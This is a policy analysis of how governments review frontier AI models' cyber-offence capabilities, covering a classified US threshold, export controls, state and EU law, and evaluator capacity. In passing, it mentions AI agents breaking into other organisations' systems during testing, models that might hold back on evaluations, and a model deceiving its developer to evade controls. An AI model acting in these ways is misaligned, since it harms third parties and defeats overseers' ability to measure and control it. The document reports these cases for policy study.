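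The government hasn't named any model that has been through the finished process. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate because OpenAI announced on 7 August that government agencies would test it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, so a full 30-day review would have had to begin by 4 August, the day of the briefing and three days before OpenAI warned the public. If Astra did go through the process, either the review took less than 30 days or the government had the model before the public knew there was a problem.

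The framework that officials presented in August also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly when a model causes harm before its release. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may fill part of this gap. One of its vice chairs is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Outsiders might never see these warnings.

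The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risk, including cybersecurity, but discussed no new rules. The task force builds on an accord that Trump signed with AI executives in September and called "morally binding". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six developers are involved and that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. If that body set a cyber threshold, the US would have a second one, written by the companies it applies to.

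### Export controls and a request to OpenAI

In June, before the framework existed, the government had already interrupted the release of two companies' models.

On 12 June, ten days after the order ruling out mandatory licences, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic the export-control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and that nobody had used this authority to control access to an AI model before. The government first let Mythos 5 return for a limited set of "trusted partners". Agencies chose these partners and did not publish their names or the selection criteria.

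Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, but it instead announced a preview limited to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
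| The government's action | A binding directive | A request |
| Immediate effect | Anthropic switched both models off for everyone | OpenAI released the model to a few partners only |
| Who chose the early users | Agencies did, for Mythos 5 | OpenAI shared the list with the government; Protect Democracy alleges that the government vetted it |
| Time until the government cleared wide access | 18 days | 12 days |

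It isn't clear how much control the government had over which customers got access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI said the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean anything from sending a list to waiting for approval of each name. Protect Democracy makes a stronger claim, but does so "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for a claim they expect to prove but can't yet.

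### Is this a licensing system?

Critics from several political camps call the arrangement "de facto licensing", meaning that companies need permission in practice though not in law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited preview. Its writer had predicted de facto licensing when Trump signed the order, and saw the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as confirmation. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's approach.

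The Center for American Progress, on the left, makes the fullest case that the government is in effect licensing AI models, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that together the steps let the government decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it to everyone, which are the decisions a licensing authority makes. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic act as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse.

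Incentives could have much the same effect even without a threat. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that customers value early access, so a developer that helps choose the trusted partners can sell something that developers outside the process can't. Because the tests are classified, a developer must also approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. The article allows for the opposite outcome too, in which nothing forces companies to take part and the framework becomes irrelevant.

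The administration's answer rests mostly on the text of the order, which makes the process voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The order sets no penalty for staying out, and a developer can still legally release a model without asking anyone. The export controls came from a separate power and, as Anthropic understood it, from concern about a particular jailbreak. They ended after less than three weeks. The administration also left out open models, which it would probably have included if it wanted control over every release.

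Both of the critics' cases happened before the framework was finished, so they are evidence of what officials were willing to do in June but not of how the finished process works. Nobody has yet documented a company that declined a review and suffered for it. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible, but OpenAI mentioned only the government's request.

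A developer will probably accept a review, with its predictable delay of up to 30 days, rather than refuse and risk an open-ended shutdown at ninety minutes' notice, whatever the order says about licences. Anthropic lost only 18 days, but it could not have known on 12 June that the controls would end on 30 June. A shutdown also cuts off customers who already depend on the model, whereas a developer can prepare a launch while officials do their tests.

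I think "de facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 was released, but it is still unproven as a description of the framework. The critics may even be too generous, because an ordinary licensing system usually has published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal, and developers have none of these here. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

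It warns that secret criteria could allow favouritism. An administration could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and turn down the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through. These cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence of anything similar, but under the present rules outsiders would have no way to notice it.

### What secrecy protects, and who pays for it

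The order makes the tests and the threshold classified. The framework itself isn't classified. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The reasons for secrecy differ a good deal from one part to the next:

| What is secret | A reason to keep it secret | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Developers could train on them, and they might reveal flaws that only the NSA knows about | Experts who could spot faulty tasks |
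| The threshold | Developers could aim just below it, and it hints at what the government can detect | Developers who can't tell whether they are covered |
| The text of the framework | Officials have given none beyond the remark above | Congress, allied governments and uninvited companies |
| The trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them | A list would show thieves where to find the model | Organisations that want to apply, and anyone checking for favouritism |

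The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. Once a test's solutions circulate, a high score may partly reflect memory, as OpenAI suspected of Astra's score on known browser flaws. If an intelligence agency's tests contain undisclosed flaws or copy real government networks, publishing them would also help attackers.

The case for secrecy is weaker for the threshold than for the tasks. AISI keeps its tasks private but publishes how many there are, how long they take humans, the token budget and the success rates. The NSA could in principle do the same and also publish the score at which a model becomes covered. A developer might then aim just below that score, but if it did so by building a weaker model, the threshold would have worked. The danger is a model that only appears weaker, because its developer tuned the harness badly or the model held back. Keeping the threshold secret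 makes it harder to aim just below it, but doesn't prevent a model's score from being lowered in these ways.

Large developers can also work out roughly where a secret threshold lies. For example, a company might submit four models in a year that score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on its internal tests. If the government says that only the last two are covered, the company knows that the threshold corresponds to a score between 55% and 70%. A company submitting its first model has no earlier results to compare, so secrecy hides the threshold best from developers that have submitted the fewest models.

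Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar complaint about the August briefing, from which officials left out most open-source developers. Fortune (2026) also reported complaints from smaller laboratories. The practical harm to many of these companies may be small, since open models are exempt and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The problem is more serious for companies with closed models not far behind the leaders, because they have to plan a launch, raise money and sign customers without knowing whether a month of government review will come first.

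This also hurts the government, because the review is voluntary. Semafor reported an industry concern that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer, because they know too little about the review. The developers the government knows least about are the most likely to stay away.

I worry most about undetected mistakes. In the proposal by Anterola and colleagues, the clause meant to guard against a lucky run has no effect, and a reader can show this in one line because the rule is public. A classified threshold could easily contain the same mistake, or leave the number of attempts open, as that proposal also does. Only someone with a security clearance, access to the document and a reason to look for errors would find out.

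Protect Democracy accepts that the tests and the threshold may stay classified. It is asking for the framework's text, the terms, the names of the participants and the criteria for trusted partners, so the best arguments for secrecy don't apply to most of its requests. It cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example of what openness can achieve. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published their own analysis based on roughly 1,300 transcripts. Outside evaluators can now design tests for that kind of failure, but they can't know whether the government's review already includes one.

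Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, said in an X post quoted by Fortune that a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". That goes a little too far, because a secret test could still catch a dangerous model, but it can't give the public a reason to believe that it would.

Allied governments are in much the same position. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, said in October that it was unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). AISI has since reported tests of Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which suggests that OpenAI can still give a foreign agency special access. The report doesn't show whether AISI can get a covered model before the American review ends.

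### A separate assessor

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, published on 9 October, is meant to catch mistakes without making the tests public. Its main objection is that the NSA director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the government checks the standard or the decisions. The director must consult other officials, but they may have neither the time nor the skill to rerun a test.

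Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-run institutions that depend on federal money. They have long-term relationships with their sponsoring agencies and can recruit technical experts whom the government might struggle to hire itself. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

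Under the proposal, the Department of War would choose qualified centres as assessors, and the agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a service and officials then decide whether agencies may use it. The centres have some advantages over commercial testers. They already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would examine, because their agreements restrict outside work.

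The comparison with FedRAMP is imperfect because cloud companies can read the security requirements beforehand and prepare for them, while the standard for AI developers would still be classified. A separate assessor therefore would not help a developer find out whether it is covered.

The centres are also less independent of the government than of OpenAI or Anthropic, which they have little reason to please. They depend on federal sponsors, and the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. Liu counts their existing work with the agencies as an advantage. It does help with speed and security, but it may make the centres less willing to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. It would help to have a different department sponsor the assessor, or to give two centres the same model without letting them see each other's results.

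Much also depends on what the centres would be allowed to examine. If they only ran the NSA's tests on each new model, they would catch errors in the testing but repeat any mistake in the standard. To find a flaw like the empty clause in the common minimum, they would need permission to challenge the threshold itself, including the number of attempts, the token budget and the choice between short tasks and whole attacks. Liu describes the centres as assessors of "evaluation standards", which suggests they would have this wider role.

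Adding an assessor takes time and money, as Liu acknowledges, and the government has a model for 30 days at most. The runs needn't take long, since a model can finish even a hard range within hours. Most of the month would probably go to reading the records for signs of cheating, trying a better harness and resolving disagreements with the NSA, so the centres would need to build and check their tests before a model arrives.

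The other half of the proposal would help outsiders more directly. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company or a small bank could then see whether it qualifies for early access to a model that finds flaws, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria when questioning the decision. Publishing them would reveal nothing about the tests. It would also make public which defenders get the tool first, settling part of the dual-use problem.

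## Laws that leave the threshold to the developer

The frontier AI laws in the EU, California and New York are public, unlike the classified US threshold, but none of them contains a cyber threshold. They require developers to write their own, and they differ in what developers must put in writing and in the consequences for a company that ignores what it wrote.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
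|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed before a developer must publish a framework | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

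### Cyber offence in the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this in its safety chapter. The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. Following it helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence.

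The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence, which it describes as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". A model can contribute to this risk by making attacks much easier for malicious people or by greatly increasing the attacks' impact. The chapter's examples include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, which developers can test with short tasks. A developer therefore can't dismiss the risk just because a person still has to plan the attack.

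For cyber offence, each signatory must write risk tiers that meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model can do, though they may also include estimates of risk.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is higher than the model has reached.

A threshold stated only as added harm, like Google DeepMind's, would probably also need a capability measure. The last condition matters for OpenAI because Astra has reached Critical, the highest cyber level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's companion document for EU law has separate tiers.

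The signatory must also justify its tiers, outline the safeguards each one requires, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the testers failed to draw out its full ability, or someone gets around the safeguards. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

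Short tasks suit the quick evaluations, such as automated tests, that signatories must run during development at trigger points they choose themselves. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment. Under the code, developers should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee these. This partly answers the objection by Riegler and colleagues that a limit on the model alone ignores that software.

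The code still doesn't specify what level of capability is too high. METR has written a sample framework for companies that want to follow the code, with a cyber tier based on autonomous attacks, but explains that developers can change the wording because the code doesn't prescribe it. The code is far more precise about who might steal a model, and has no similar definition of the attackers a model might help. Signatories must protect their models against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft.

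Regulators see much more than the public does. The Commission's AI Office gets the developer's full, unredacted framework within five business days of the framework's approval. It also gets at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the Commission can enforce

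Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this doesn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. A Commission implementing regulation sets out how independent experts can take part in evaluations.

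Access to the model is probably the most important of these powers for a cyber threshold. If a company reports that its model is below a tier, the Commission can run its own test with a better harness or a larger token budget.

The first enforcement effort concerns containment rather than thresholds. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing, the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with issues such as security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor use (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still studying the replies on 6 December and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

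These cases may show how far the Act applies before release. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Commission's legal powers. If the lawyers are right, a developer could ignore its own cyber tier during internal testing without breaking the Act.

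The chairs of the safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and suggested that the Commission explore other criteria, including capability.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

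Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

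- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The cyber clause is much narrower than the weapons clause, which covers expert help to a person. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts more or less alone. If a criminal chooses the targets and gives the model one short task at a time, the attack arguably falls outside the definition, even if it does $2 billion of damage. A thousand attacks that each do $2 million of damage would also fall outside it, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A developer may therefore not need a threshold for short cyber tasks under SB 53, though it could use one as an early warning of autonomous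 attacks.

A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The law doesn't require these thresholds to be measurable or set at any particular level. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for the change.

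California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish these documents or report a serious incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the narrow cyber clause could easily remain even after better evidence about short tasks appears.

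New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk.

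New York's law differs from California's in some ways that could matter for thresholds. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles thresholds. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California. Neither state's definition is likely to cover a model that breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone, unless the damage is enormous or the model deceived its developer to get around its controls.

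A large developer also can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a company can file it whatever its cyber threshold is.

Both laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't itself repeal either law.

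### One model and two thresholds

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, train a model together and then assess it separately. (The companies and all the figures are invented.) In each company's tests, the model completes a simulated attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, with no human help.

Alder's framework sets the threshold at one success in ten attempts and promises to limit access to verified users once a model reaches it. Birch's threshold is "significant help with severe attacks", and the company "may consider" more safeguards once a model reaches it. Birch decides that the help isn't significant, because nobody was defending the simulated network. Both companies then release the model to everyone.

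| Law | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Has broken its own framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million | Probably no violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, or up to $3 million if it has violated the law before | Might fail the duty to describe its threshold "in detail" |
| EU code, if both have signed it | Should have held the model back until it judged the risk acceptable | Must write a measurable tier and justify it |

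Both releases endanger the public equally, but California can easily penalise only the company that made the clearer promise. The attorney general might have a case against Birch if it announced that its tests had found no sign of dangerous cyber ability, but Birch could defend a more careful statement as reasonable and made in good faith. Birch must publish a summary of its results, but the summary might state only that the model was below the threshold and omit the two successes.

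Alder might also avoid a penalty by changing its framework before it releases the model. It could adopt Birch's wording on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the new text and its reasons for the change by 31 March. SB 53 sets no waiting period before a change takes effect, although a court might decide that the published version still applied on the day of release.

Birch would have more trouble in the EU, because "significant help" is hard to measure. But it could replace those words with "at least nine successes in ten attempts". That tier is measurable, describes a capability, and is higher than the model has reached. It is also extremely lenient, since a model that succeeds in 70% of attempts would have only a 15% chance of reaching it in a given test, but would almost certainly reach Alder's tier.

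The AI Office could still object that Birch's tier leaves too small a safety margin or that its justification is weak, and could test the model itself. It would then have to argue about how much risk is acceptable, because the code sets no number that Birch has failed to meet. So the EU could probably make Birch clarify its threshold, and might be able to make Birch tighten it. Neither state law gives officials a comparable way to challenge a clear but lenient threshold.

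### The argument over self-written thresholds

Models' cyber capabilities can advance faster than legislation, which is a good reason to leave the details to developers. The RAISE Act will take effect about 18 and a half months after the legislature first passed it. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it would grow about fifteenfold in that time. A threshold that only the best models could reach in June 2025 would probably cover nearly every new leading model by January 2027. A law that named a particular test would have become just as outdated, whereas OpenAI could drop two saturated tests from its assessments without asking a legislature.

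Developers also know their own models best, and SB 53 lists the use of industry expertise among its aims. The laws make voluntary promises binding. Before 2026, a company that broke its framework mainly risked its reputation, but now it can also face a penalty. CSET considers the EU code's safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

A breach of a precise framework is easier to prove. Suppose a company wants to be free to release a model that may be dangerous. A regulator might have an 80% chance of proving that the release broke a precise framework, but only a 5% chance with a vague one. These probabilities are invented for illustration. If the penalty is $1 million, vagueness saves the company an expected $750,000, which hardly matters to a business with more than $500 million in revenue. If the penalty is $300 million, or 3% of a $10 billion turnover,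 vagueness saves it an expected $225 million. Larger fines for breaking one's own framework therefore give companies a stronger reason to write a vague one, so the EU's larger fines need to go with its demand for measurable tiers.

Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and concluded that current frameworks may work better for companies' own learning than for outside accountability. They reached this conclusion before the Commission could enforce the Act, so it applies better to the frameworks than to the EU's present powers.

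Enforcing the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would require a body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences. The Commission now has much of that power. But it could not simply add their trigger to the current code, because the code lets signatories choose their own tiers and because a mistake in a shared test would affect every company at once.

A more modest change would regulate how developers write their thresholds but let them decide how strict to be. A law could require every framework to specify the seven items of a complete threshold, including the task and its length, the success rate and the consequence. New York's new office might be able to ask for this through its reporting rules. Birch could still choose a lenient threshold, but its customers and regulators would see that it acts only after nine successes in ten, while Alder acts after one.

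## Who in government can write the standard

If a law required companies to write clear thresholds, officials would still have to judge whether each threshold was any good. If the government wrote the thresholds, officials would also have to choose the tests and the numbers. Both jobs need people who understand both AI models and hacking, and most of those people work for the developers. Egan, Michaels and Withers warned in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies.

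### A small centre with a large mandate

The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI centre at NIST. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the 2025 mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI helps industry develop voluntary standards, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous abilities, including cyber. It could therefore write a cyber threshold, but developers would not have to follow it.

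Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings this to about $15 million a year. The think tank IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, leaving nothing for computing.

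The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Axios reported that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director has run the centre since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent head.

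CAISI's recent published cyber evaluations have mostly covered Chinese models. In one of them, NIST reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The block can't have been complete, because a joint assessment with the UK came out in July. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department in August to justify the reported block, and in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

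Blocking publication would harm a standard more than a test, because officials can still use a secret test result, but outside experts can't correct a draft standard they haven't seen.

The centre may also be losing some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could now be altered or toned down to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring it more money. Both could be right, since being closer to the president would make it easier for the centre to get a threshold adopted but also easier for a company that disliked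 the threshold to get it changed.

### The specialists at the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA sets the classified threshold and NIST only advises. This makes sense if we consider only staffing. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says the NSA has one of the government's strongest technical cyber workforces.

CISA and the Treasury, which share the work on the classified tests, look weaker. Horizon wrote in June that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. IFP adds that CISA, whose job is to defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos Preview weeks after the model's release. The Treasury had done little on AI policy before April 2026.

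The US government employs people who could write a cyber threshold, but most of them probably work in secret. The centre can work in public but has little money. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations, and Horizon considered the centre's future role an open question.

The centre and the NSA already have a way to work together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from the NSA, Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Through it, the centre could draft a public threshold and the NSA could check it against classified tests without revealing the tests.

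However, technical skill doesn't guarantee influence. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline in June, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

### Why a standard takes more work than a test

To run an existing test, a team needs access to the model, a harness, a token budget and people to read the records. A standard involves at least four further jobs:

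1. **Drafting.** Somebody has to choose the tasks, the success rate, the budget and the consequence, and justify each choice.
2. **Consultation.** Developers, security firms and other agencies comment on the draft. Staff have to work out which objections are sound and which come from companies that would like a higher threshold.
3. **Validation.** Several teams run the test on the same models to see whether they get the same answer, and whether models above the line are really more dangerous than models below it.
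4. **Upkeep.** Staff replace tests that have saturated or leaked, and decide whether the old pass mark still means the same thing on the new test.

IFP estimates that a fully equipped centre would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million on monitoring the field and running evaluations. At $350,000 per specialist, that is about 70 people for the first job and 39 for the second. The $24.6 million covers building tests as well as writing standards, so the cost of a standard alone is still unknown.

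IFP expects most of the development work to come early because it thinks finished tests can run for many years without major updates. This is much too optimistic for cyber. OpenAI, for example, retired two cyber tests within about seven months of its first High model. A team writing a cyber standard couldn't move on to other work after the first edition.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has said that the centre should concentrate on standards because that is "what NIST is really good at", MeriTalk reports. In July 2026 he told a House hearing that it also needed talented people for testing. The second view seems more realistic for cyber, because someone who drafts a standard without having run the tests is likely to get details such as the token budget wrong.

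The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that there are "no widely accepted evaluation criteria" for the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI.

### Kimi K3 in a week

In July 2026 the British and American institutes showed how quickly existing staff can run existing tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the release.

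The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. For the other test, The Last Ones, they allowed ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution, the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
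| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, so the eight-point gap is modest evidence, but Kimi K3 also got further on the range, where GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

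A threshold has to define success. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever producing a complete exploit, so its score must come from partial progress. It would cross a threshold of "30% on ExploitBench" but not one of "at least one complete exploit".

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, and it has several limits:

- **Few tests.** Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a selection. UK AISI planned to test it on the same basis as other open-weight models, including separate short tasks, once the weights were public.
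- **A shaky overall score.** The institutes combine results from many tests on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that is 400 points ahead of one with a 50% chance would succeed about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on this scale rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than that of the other models.
- **Different safeguards.** The evaluators switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.
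- **No defenders.** The Last Ones is an undefended network with a planted route in.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that the results therefore don't compare Kimi K3 with the US models that customers actually use. For an ordinary user, the gap could be smaller than in the table, or reversed on requests the US models refuse.

The week's assessment did not include writing a standard. It used tests that Carnegie Mellon and AISI had already built, and it doesn't define a score at which anybody must act. "Significantly below" the leading models is a relative level, which keeps rising because those models keep improving.

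Under the common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose, Kimi K3's one completion would have been enough to require enhanced safeguards. The institutes published that result four days before the weights were scheduled for release. Once weights are released, no developer can enforce safeguards on other people's copies. Neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait. A standard would have given officials a clear reason to object, but they would still have needed some influence over a Chinese company.

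### Britain and the EU

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The two funding comparisons are consistent if Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press didn't, and they imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

| Body | Yearly money | Staff | Power over developers |
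|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of AISI's | None of its own |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | More than three times CAISI's | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, by the Commission's count | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines |

The extra money seems to have paid for better testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This may understate the American contribution, because a developer might not publish everything a government tells it.

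But AISI hasn't produced a cyber threshold either. It publishes models' results but no score at which a developer must act, and it has no regulatory powers. According to Transformer, AISI still has more influence than CAISI because it works closely with other agencies, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI's staff could probably draft a good threshold if a minister asked them to, so a shortage of specialists can't be the only reason there isn't one.

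The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Its staff count isn't directly comparable with theirs, because the office also funds research and promotes the use of AI. It relied on outside experts to chair the drafting of the code of practice, and the code leaves developers to define the cyber tiers.

### Deadlines without standards

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't concern cyber thresholds, but they show what can happen when a deadline arrives before the standards. Companies were counting on technical standards to work out how to comply.

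In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The EU then postponed the first high-risk rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

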